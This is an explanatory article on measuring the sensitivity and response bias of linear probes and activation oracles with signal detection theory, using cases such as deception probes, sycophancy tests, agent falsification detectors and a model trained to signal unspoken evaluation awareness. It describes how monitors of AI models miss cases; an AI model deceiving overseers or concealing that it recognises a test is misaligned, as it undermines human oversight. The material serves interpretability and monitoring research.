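# Separating sensitivity from response bias in probe and activation-oracle results

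## What probes and activation oracles report, and why accuracy alone misleads

A large language model turns text into numbers, computes with them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between, hoping to learn things that the model's written answers may leave out, such as whether a response is deceptive or whether the model has recognised a conversation as a test. Nobody can interpret these numbers by eye, so researchers build instruments that convert them into claims such as "this response is deceptive". A readout is any such instrument, and the target model is the model being examined.

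A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about those activations in words. Both produce an answer for every input, even when the input contains nothing relevant, and both may lean towards one answer. A published success rate therefore reflects both the evidence that the probe or oracle extracts and any bias towards the answer that happened to be right. Psychologists had the same problem when they tested human observers, and they adopted signal detection theory to separate the two.

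### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector at a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the output of every component up to that layer. An activation is this vector for one token at one layer. Some components move information between tokens, so the activation at a full stop can contain some information from the whole paragraph before it.

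A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the intercept:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activation, the w's are the weights and b is the intercept. The probe outputs "yes" if the score is above a threshold. To train it, researchers collect activations from texts with known labels, then use an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights and intercept so that the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

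The threshold is chosen separately from the probe's weights. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages the weighted sums over all the tokens of a prompt, adds the intercept, scales the result to between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. They chose that threshold afterwards, on validation data, to minimise a weighted mix of errors in which false alarms on harmless prompts counted most. A company with other priorities could keep the same probe, lower the threshold and report that it catches more attacks.

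Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the target model, so a high probing score shows a correlation between the activations and the property. It doesn't show whether the target model uses that information.

### How an activation oracle works

A probe detects only the property labeled in its training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a readout that would take any question in plain language. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of added, trained weights, and using it takes four steps.

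1. The researcher runs the target model on some text and records the activations of one or more tokens at a chosen layer. In training, the team drew them from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each recorded activation, and then the question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?"
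3. The oracle starts to process this prompt. After its second layer, the software rescales each recorded activation and adds it to the vector that the oracle has computed at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation, h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, and the double bars mean length. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by the length of h then makes the added part exactly as long as the vector already there. This lets one oracle accept activations from different layers without tuning for each. It also has a cost: whatever information the length of v carried is gone, and an activation with nothing relevant in it arrives at the same strength as one full of evidence. An earlier method replaced h outright.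 When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at this layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, which is why they add instead.

The team trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. The largest group has 600,000 context-prediction examples, in which the oracle receives activations from web text or chat logs and must produce the tokens just before or after them (up to 20 according to the paper's main text, up to 50 according to its appendix). Another 336,000 come from seven existing classification datasets, which the team recast as yes-or-no questions about such things as sentiment, verb tense and the truth of a statement, with roughly as many "yes" answers as "no". The remaining 64,000 concern the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. For these, the oracle receives activations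 from a conversation and must answer questions such as what tone the assistant takes.

Six in ten examples in this mixture reward the oracle for reconstructing nearby text, so it may answer a question by recovering the words and reasoning from them, a shortcut known as text inversion. None of the examples reward it for admitting ignorance, and Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

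Later activation oracles keep the same basic approach but change the details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, fed in activations from five neighbouring layers at once, strengthened the injection, and replaced the system-prompt questions with questions about the target model's own reasoning. Their score on their own benchmark, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target model, each added at the corresponding layer of the oracle, but it still has placeholder tokens followed by a question.

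In its account of the method, Anthropic describes the hope that oracles could serve as probes "on demand", since the researcher only has to write a question, but also warns that an oracle may be too expressive. For example, the target model may have registered several facts about a user without concluding from them that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and give it as its answer. A probe that only computes a weighted sum is much less able to do this.

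### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

Whatever the readout, a yes-or-no answer about a case can turn out in four ways.

| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Readout answers "yes" | Hit | False alarm |
| Readout answers "no" | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of cases with the property. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without it. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it depends on a third quantity as well, the base rate p, which is how common the property is among the cases examined:

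accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Take 100 rollouts, meaning 100 complete runs of a target model, of which 10 are deceptive. Three readouts judge them.

| Readout | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | H | F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "honest" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Always "deceptive" | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Informative probe | 8 | 2 | 18 | 72 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

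The first readout is right 90% of the time without using the activations at all. The informative probe is less accurate, even though it catches eight deceptive rollouts out of ten. Choosing among the three by accuracy would therefore favor the readout that never flags a rollout, while choosing by hit rate would favor the one that flags them all. The problem with accuracy also arises in practice. *Why2Speak* (2026), which includes a probing study of when a model decides to step into a conversation, uses a different measure because predicting the more common class already gave high accuracy on its data.

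Using both rates avoids the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, state that H and F fully describe performance on a yes-or-no task, while the proportion of correct answers confounds sensitivity with response bias. In the table, both useless readouts have H equal to F, meaning they output "deceptive" as often when it is false as when it is true. Signal detection theory converts the two rates into d′, which measures sensitivity, and the criterion c, which measures where the threshold is.

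Balancing the data so that half the cases have the property keeps a constant answer from scoring well, but accuracy can still make a good readout look useless. An oracle that answers "Yes" or "No" first computes a score for each word, called a logit, and ordinarily outputs the word with the higher score. The logit margin is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". Suppose the margins scatter around −4 for 50 deceptive rollouts and around −6 for 50 honest ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Practically every margin is below zero, so the oracle answers "No" almost every time and scores about 50%, the same as random guessing. But the deceptive rollouts tend to have higher margins, and answering "Yes" whenever the margin is above −5, instead of above 0, would give a hit rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

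A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold would have shown this. The usual one is AUC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, the AUC is about 0.92.

Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the Qwen family often defaulted to "No" whatever the question, even though the original recipe had balanced yes and no answers in training. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give the answer its user seems to want, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of near-chance oracles were largely an artefact of the fixed threshold. That probably goes too far for the report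 they had in mind, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), which gave an AUC of only 0.60 for sycophancy. A default answer can depress an AUC computed from the final words, but not one computed from the margins. The 0.60 figure is also rough, because the test used ten prompts of each kind.

A high AUC alone does not make a probe a usable detector, because someone still has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive trajectories at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Either detection rate would be nearly uninterpretable if reported without its false-alarm rate.

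### Two questions for any decoding rate

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. To answer, a reader needs to know how the readout would have scored if the activations had carried no information about the property. For the 100 rollouts above, answering "honest" every time gives 90% accuracy, so a score of 87.8 would fall below that baseline.

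With oracles the default answer is harder to guess in advance. Jakkli and colleagues gave a target model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle to predict the result before the model wrote it. The numbers 10 and 12 turned up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. Had the test set contained many sums that come to 12, the oracle would have seemed to be doing arithmetic. (They add a caveat: the right number may have stood high among the oracle's candidates without coming first, which they did not test.)

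The format of the question can also change a score. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle was given the same activations with two forms of question. It identified the target model's upcoming answer in 2 of 16 cases when the question was open and in 11 of 16 when the question offered "walk" or "drive". But random guessing between two words gets about 8 of 16, and because all 16 cases belonged to the "walk" group, a readout that always answered "walk" would have scored 16.

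A hit rate alone cannot show that a readout distinguishes two states, because it covers only one of them. Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on both, using prompts that either included or withheld a fact needed to solve a problem. They found 54 short stretches of reasoning that could appear word for word in both versions, and asked the oracle each time whether information was missing. When nothing was missing, it answered yes in 59% of cases. When the fact was withheld, its classification changed in only one of the 54 cases, so its hit rate must be within about two percentage points of its false-alarm rate. Reported without that false-alarm rate, a hit rate of about 59% would look like a modest success.

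The two states must also differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. In *Why2Speak*, many of the examples where the model should stay silent came from ordinary background dialogue, while the examples where it should speak came from reconstructed scenes, so a probe could do well by telling the two sources apart. When the comparison was limited to one type of scene, the probe's performance at predicting the decision before the model reasoned fell close to that of a text-only baseline, but its performance after the reasoning stayed near the ceiling.

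Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether readouts can detect that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Sorting conversations by whether they came from benchmarks or real users would not have worked, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. So they trained a model to put the sign § in its response when it recognises an evaluation, and compared rollouts with and without the sign, using activations from before it appeared. They scored the oracle by the AUC of its logit difference between "evaluation" and "deployment", and averaged over both orders of the two options to offset any preference for a position. Neither the probes nor the oracles consistently beat chance. A fixed preference for one word cannot explain that failure, although it could have if they had reported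 accuracy. It is still unclear whether the activations they sampled lacked the information or the readouts failed to extract it.

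## Computing sensitivity and criterion from published counts

Signal detection theory dates from the early 1950s, and David Green and John Swets described it for psychologists in an influential book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, noise plays on every trial and a faint tone on some, and a listener says each time whether there was a tone. The theory separates how well the listener hears the tone from how readily the listener says yes.

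The distinction soon proved useful outside the laboratory. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that researchers later traced part of this disagreement to response bias. Some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image positive.

### Two distributions and one threshold

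Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the model behind the method. Each trial gives the observer a single number that summarises the evidence for a signal. The number varies across trials even when the stimulus stays the same, but it is higher on average when the signal is present. The observer says yes whenever the number exceeds a threshold.

Psychologists cannot observe this number in people. Interpretability researchers can record it, because a linear probe's score and an oracle's logit margin are both numbers of this kind. But many papers publish only counts of right and wrong answers, so their readers, like psychologists, must infer the two distributions from two rates.

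The inference uses the function Φ and its inverse, z. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The function z converts a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.84) ≈ 1. In Excel, NORMSINV computes z.

Now measure the evidence on a scale where the cases without the property have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that the cases with the property are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean of d′. If the readout answers "yes" above a threshold k, then

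F = 1 − Φ(k) = Φ(−k), so z(F) = −k

H = Φ(d′ − k), so z(H) = d′ − k

Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold and leaves the sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two means, d′/2, to the threshold. Substituting for k and d′ gives

c = k − d′/2 = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A readout with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 has z(H) = 0.842 and z(F) = −0.253, so d′ is about 1.095 and c is about −0.29. The negative c means the readout leans towards "yes". Its balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, is 0.70.

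If the evidence stays the same but the threshold rises until c = 1.5, inverting the formulas gives H = Φ(d′/2 − c) ≈ 0.17 and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) ≈ 0.02, so balanced accuracy falls to about 0.58. A reader who saw only 0.70 and 0.58 would probably conclude that the first readout extracts more information, although the two differ only in threshold.

In general,

balanced accuracy = ½[Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

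For any positive d′, this is highest at c = 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2). The readout in the example can therefore reach at most 0.71, and it was already close to that at c = −0.29.

Two systems can also have the same accuracy with thresholds on opposite sides of the midpoint. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how well language models distinguish cases where they should call an external tool from cases where they should not. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. On a sample of 600 examples, gemma's criterion was 0.78. Together with its balanced accuracy, that implies a d′ of about 1.0, which would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.70 if the threshold were at the midpoint.

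### Comparing criteria across papers

Papers define c differently. Vuorre, in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, warns that some treatments drop the minus sign, which makes a positive value mean a bias towards "yes". Landy keeps the sign but measures from the mean of the noise distribution instead of the midpoint. In his worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. This gives d′ = 1.17, with c = 0.39 on his definition and −0.20 on the midpoint definition. A reader who took 0.39 for a midpoint value would conclude that this slightly lenient observer was reluctant to say "yes".

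Even with an agreed definition, c locates the threshold relative to one particular pair of groups. Suppose a probe's threshold is 1 on the scale above. On a test set with blatant examples of deception, whose mean score is 3, the midpoint is 1.5 and c is −0.5. On a set with subtle examples, whose mean score is 1, the midpoint is 0.5 and c is +0.5. The same probe therefore counts as lenient on the first set and strict on the second. For this reason, Dong and colleagues hold that criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable, and they built a test with a fixed zero point. They add that c reflects every tendency in the answers, including a preference for the word "No".

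### Recovering the two rates

Some papers report neither H nor F but give enough to work them out. Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision, P, is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. With the base rate p,

F = H × (1 − P)/P × p/(1 − p)

The informative probe that judged 100 rollouts, 10 of them deceptive, had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 8/26, or about 0.31. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.20, so d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. If a paper reports accuracy instead of precision, F = 1 − (accuracy − pH)/(1 − p). Accuracy alone is not enough, because many pairs of H and F give the same accuracy.

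In Jakkli and colleagues' test for missing information, the oracle's hit rate was within about two percentage points of its 59% false-alarm rate. That puts d′ within about 0.05 of zero and c between about −0.20 and −0.25. The oracle was biased towards reporting missing information and had almost no ability to detect it.

A negative d′ means the readout outputs "yes" more often when the property is absent than when it is present. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute such values to sampling error or to observers who confuse the two responses. Response bias cannot produce them under the equal-variance model, because moving the threshold doesn't change which group has the higher mean. A clearly negative value therefore suggests swapped labels, or a score that is lower on average when the property is present.

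### The ROC curve and the area under it

Lowering the threshold raises both H and F, which traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Under the equal-variance model, all points on a given curve have the same d′, and c determines where a point lies on the curve.

The area under this curve, AUC, follows from d′ because it is also the chance that a case with the property outscores one without it. The difference between two such scores has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, hence a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the difference is positive is

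AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For the readout with d′ = 1.10 this gives 0.78. The table converts other values, assuming equal variances.

| d′ | AUC | Best balanced accuracy | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 95% |

At an AUC of 0.92, a monitor held to 1% false alarms would miss more than six in ten positive cases.

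The conversion also works in reverse, as d′ = √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this formula to compare language models' answers with linear probes, so that neither result depends on a threshold. An AUC of 1 would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps the AUC at 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the size of the smaller group. The highest possible d′ is then 3.64 with 100 pairs and 4.54 with 748 pairs, so two perfect readouts tested on different amounts of data get different scores.

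A default answer can lower an AUC computed from final yes-or-no answers because those answers give only one point on the ROC curve, (F, H). The program draws straight lines from (0, 0) to (F, H) and on to (1, 1), and the area under them is (1 + H − F)/2, which is the balanced accuracy. The readout with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 would get 0.70 this way instead of 0.78, and 0.58 after its threshold moved to c = 1.5. An AUC that matches the balanced accuracy to the last digit is a sign that it was computed from binary answers.

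### When the two groups have different spreads

So far both groups have had the same standard deviation, but there is no special reason to expect this. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) points out that in human detection experiments the internal signal often varies more when the target is present. For a deception probe, the honest rollouts might resemble each other while the deceptive ones range from flagrant lies to small omissions.

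Let the cases with the property have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and keep the other group at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then z(F) is still −k, but z(H) = (μ − k)/σ, so

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

The ROC becomes a straight line, called the z-ROC, when its axes show z(F) and z(H) instead of the raw rates. Its slope, s = 1/σ, is the standard deviation of the group without the property divided by that of the group with it. The slope is 1 when the two variances are equal and below 1 when the group with the property has the larger variance.

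Subtracting z(F) from both sides shows the trouble with a single pair of rates:

z(H) − z(F) = μ/σ + (1 − s) × k

Unless the slope s is 1, the quantity usually reported as d′ depends on the threshold k. In the following example, s is 0.6 and μ/σ is 1.

| Threshold k | F | H | d′ from this pair | c from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 95% | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
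| 1 | 16% | 66% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2% | 42% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

d′ triples across the rows, although the evidence is the same in each. Someone comparing a cautious readout with a lenient one could easily mistake this increase for a difference in sensitivity.

The remedy is a measure that takes the slope into account. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, recommend

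dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

This is the distance between the two means divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. It equals d′ when s = 1, and it is 1.21 in every row of the table. The readout with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 lies on almost the same curve, because with a slope of 0.6 its dₐ is also about 1.21. Its d′ is much lower than the last row's (1.1 against 1.8), but its dₐ is about the same.

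Stanislaw and Todorov give the matching formula for the area, AUC = Φ(intercept/√(1 + s²)). Combining it with the definition of dₐ gives dₐ = √2 × z(AUC). An advantage of starting from the AUC is therefore that, when the variances differ, the figure Laubrock's method would label d′ is dₐ.

Levi and colleagues simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had equal sensitivity but different bias, and counted how often each measure showed a significant difference. A sound measure should do so about 5% of the time. The usual d′, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the AUC built from straight lines between a few points all exceeded that rate in many settings. Only dₐ stayed near 5% in almost all of them. More data does not help, because it reduces noise but not the systematic error. In earlier simulations by Rotello and colleagues, the share of false findings rose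 to 100% as the samples grew, so a mistaken conclusion would replicate every time.

A yes-or-no table gives only one point, which isn't enough to estimate the slope. To estimate it, a researcher applies several thresholds to the recorded scores, converts each pair of rates to z values and fits a line. Landy recommends a maximum-likelihood fit because both z values have sampling error, which makes ordinary regression unsuitable. Only the order of the scores affects the ROC, so the scores needn't be normally distributed as long as some order-preserving change of scale would make both groups normal.

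Landy also describes threshold models, in which an observer either detects the signal or guesses, so the ROC consists of two straight segments. An oracle that recovers a telltale word from some activations and nothing useful from the rest might fit such a model better.

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* suggests that a single number can summarise a real readout badly. Under equal variances, its AUC of 0.979 would correspond to a d′ of 2.9 and a hit rate of about 71% at 1% false alarms, but the actual hit rate was 18.9%. Computed from each single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is 2.2 at the threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns and 1.4 at the one that flagged 1%. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the hits count whole trajectories and the false alarms count turns. Still, the fall in d′ as the threshold rises implies a zROC slope above 1, which would fit a long tail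 of high scores among the neutral turns.

### Slopes measured in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, estimated z-ROC slopes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions from two datasets at seven temperatures (the temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is). Cacioli treated correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise, and used the average log-probability per token that the model gave to its own answer as the evidence. The ROC therefore shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

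The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. Cacioli's abstract gives the overall range as 0.52 to 0.84, but also reports a slope as high as 0.87 for the base model. If both distributions are normal, the confidence scores of correct answers spread 1.9 times as widely as those of wrong answers at a slope of 0.52, and 1.2 times as widely at 0.84. The slope for human recognition memory is typically 0.8. Moving the threshold up by one standard deviation adds 0.48 to a single-pair d′ at a slope of 0.52, and 0.16 at 0.84. Cacioli attributes the low slopes to a mix of correct answers, some of which are facts the model has learned thoroughly and others at the edge of its knowledge, while wrong answers are best guesses that cluster in between.

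The exact ratios are less certain than the direction. Cacioli also fitted the two normal curves directly and estimated the ratio of their standard deviations, which should equal the slope. For Mistral on the TriviaQA dataset at temperature 1, both are 0.57. For the base model, the slope is 0.78 but the fitted ratio is 1.17, which would mean the wrong answers have the wider spread. Cacioli takes such gaps as a sign that the distributions are not quite normal. Grading errors add to the uncertainty. A human check found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, and each missed match counts a correct answer as wrong.

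The sensitivity figures are more suspect because the paper's printed formula for dₐ multiplies z(H) by the slope, where it should multiply z(F). The figures can be checked against the published AUCs, since dₐ should equal √2 × z(AUC). These are the values for TriviaQA at temperature 1.

| Model | AUC | Reported dₐ | dₐ recomputed from AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 1.39 | 1.06 |
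| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.713 | 1.97 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.836 | 1.45 | 1.38 |

The AUCs rank Llama-3-8B-Instruct above Mistral, whereas Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and merely has a more lenient criterion. Cacioli warns that grouping scores into bins inflated Mistral's dₐ and prefers values of 1.45 to 1.59, but those are still nearly twice the recomputed figure. The AUCs of the two Llama models also differ clearly, and the recomputed gap in their dₐ is about 0.3. This weakens Cacioli's conclusion that instruction tuning mainly shifts the criterion, which draws on the almost equal dₐ values reported for the two models.

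The study's main hypothesis was that temperature would act as a pure criterion shift, and it failed. Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also raised the AUC for every model on both datasets. Accuracy meanwhile fell, in the base model from 59.2% to 33.6% on TriviaQA. The reason is that temperature changes which answers the model gives, so the cases under comparison are no longer the same. (Other attempts to shift a model's bias while leaving d′ alone have used the order of the answer options or a stated base rate.)

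None of these slopes comes from probe scores or an oracle's margins, so it would be wrong to apply 0.52 or 0.84 to a probing result, but they are a good reason not to assume equal variances. Researchers who have the scores can report the AUC and the slope. A reader who has only one pair of hit and false-alarm rates for each readout can recompute dₐ for a few plausible slopes and check whether the conclusion changes, or can compare only readouts with similar false-alarm rates.

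### Rates of 0 or 1

The z function has no finite value at 0 or 1, and small test sets produce such rates all the time. The usual remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov call the loglinear correction, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases in each group:

H = (hits + 0.5)/(cases with the property + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(cases without the property + 1)

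Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every result, even when no rate is 0 or 1. In Landy's example with 60 trials of each kind, it changes d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15. A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, but this biases the sensitivity estimate.

After the correction, the d′ for a perfect result still depends on the number of cases. A readout with 10 hits out of 10 and no false alarms out of 10 gets d′ = 3.4, while one with 50 hits out of 50 and no false alarms out of 50 gets 4.7. From either value, we can conclude only that the test was too small or too easy to find the readout's limit.

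When the groups differ in size, the correction can produce a nonzero d′ for a readout that gives the same answer to every input. If 10 of 100 rollouts are deceptive, a readout that calls all 100 honest has a corrected hit rate of 0.5/11 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/91, which gives d′ = 0.85. A readout that always answers "deceptive" gets −0.85. When both uncorrected rates are 0 or both are 1, it is safer to set d′ to zero, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe as the usual practice.

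That zero is calculated from the answers alone and may badly understate the evidence behind them. For the invented oracle with margins around −4 and −6, the counts give d′ = 0 and a corrected c of 2.3, while the margins give d′ = 2 and c = 5. No correction to the counts can recover the information lost when the margins were thresholded.

### Intervals and repeated readings

A d′ without a confidence interval is hard to judge. If the rates H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 come from 50 cases of each kind, a large-sample approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 for d′ and −0.56 to −0.03 for c. With 10 cases of each kind, the interval for d′ would run from about −0.1 to 2.3, so the same rates would be compatible with no sensitivity.

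The bootstrap gives an interval without such an approximation. A program draws cases at random from the original data, with replacement, until it has a new dataset of the same size. It recomputes d′ and c, repeats the procedure 1,000 times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the original data contain no false alarms, as can happen in a small test, none of the resampled datasets will contain any either, and the interval will be too narrow.

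The bootstrap must resample independent units. Researchers often take activations from many tokens of one rollout, or ask an oracle several questions about one prompt, and those readings tend to be right or wrong together. The program should therefore draw whole rollouts or whole prompts and keep all the readings from each. Suppose a study has 20 readings from each of 10 rollouts. If the readings within a rollout were identical, an interval that treated all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Laubrock resamples articles for one dataset because its 103 newspaper segments come from only 14 articles.

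Pooling answers across wordings can distort the estimate of d′. Suppose an oracle has d′ = 2 under two wordings of a question, with c = 1 for the first and c = −1 for the second. Pooling the answers gives H = 0.74 and F = 0.26, so the estimated d′ is only 1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise combining data only from observers with similar bias and sensitivity. For oracles, that means computing d′ separately for each wording before averaging.

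Vuorre shows how to handle both problems in one regression. Code each case as +0.5 if the property is present and −0.5 if it is absent, and fit

probability of "yes" = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × code)

The slope b₁ is d′ and the intercept b₀ is −c, and the software gives an interval for each. For one participant in a memory experiment with 300 trials, Vuorre obtains d′ = 1.38 with an interval from 1.07 to 1.68. A multilevel version estimates d′ and c for each participant, along with the average of each across participants. The same model can use prompts or rollouts as the groups instead of participants, and it can handle groups with unequal numbers of readings or no false alarms.

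### Sensitivity to what?

A high d′ with a narrow interval shows that the readout's evidence differs between two groups of cases, but not which difference between the groups the readout responds to. Laubrock trained probes to distinguish German texts by people from German texts by AI systems, and the probes separated the two well. Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, without access to activations, did too. A probe that responds only to vocabulary could have the same d′ as one that responds to the model's own assessment of who wrote the text.

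Belinkov's caution that a model may not use the information a probe finds also applies to d′. Laubrock also tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes told true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models made little use of the distinction in their own answers. To find out what shapes an answer, a researcher has to intervene on the activations and check whether the answer changes, as Laubrock did by copying internal states from one version of a model into another.

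## Checking what a trained probe contributes by itself

A probe can score highly even when the activations don't hold the property in any interesting sense. Vocabulary is one of several possible causes, and no single control catches them all. The probe may predict the more common class. It may memorise which label goes with which word, so the score reflects the probe's training more than the target model's computation. Or it may respond to a nuisance, meaning another difference between the two sets of texts, such as length, format or topic.

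### Majority-class and shuffled-label baselines

The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested three probing methods on a copy of the language model GPT-2 whose weights they had reset to random values. The task was to say whether two phrases refer to the same thing. All three methods scored 78.33%, which is exactly the majority-class baseline and well above the 50% expected from guessing. The probes had almost certainly learned only to give the majority answer. A probe can do that with its intercept alone, and a constant answer has a d′ of zero.

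For a shuffled-label baseline, researchers reassign the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on held-out cases. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.332 with shuffled labels on a three-way task, which is about chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. A shuffled-label score clearly above chance would suggest a leak, such as the same text appearing in both the training and test data.

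Passing the shuffled-label test is only weak evidence that a probe detects the intended property. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the property, but also between the labels and every nuisance variable. If text length correlates with the real labels, a probe that detects only length will therefore score well on real labels and at chance on shuffled ones, as a good probe would.

### Control tasks and selectivity

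In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well a probe could score by memorising words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real task. Every occurrence of a word had the same tag, whatever its role in the sentence.

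The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and storing its tag. It can do this for any test word that also occurred in training, but has to guess the tags of the others. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on activations from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

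| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

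On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6 and the one with a single hidden layer had −0.7. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for the simplest probe, but its table lists that figure for a version with dropout.) The hidden-layer probe was 3.3 points more accurate on the real task, but we can't tell from its low selectivity whether this gain came from memorising or from syntactic information that the simplest probe could not extract.

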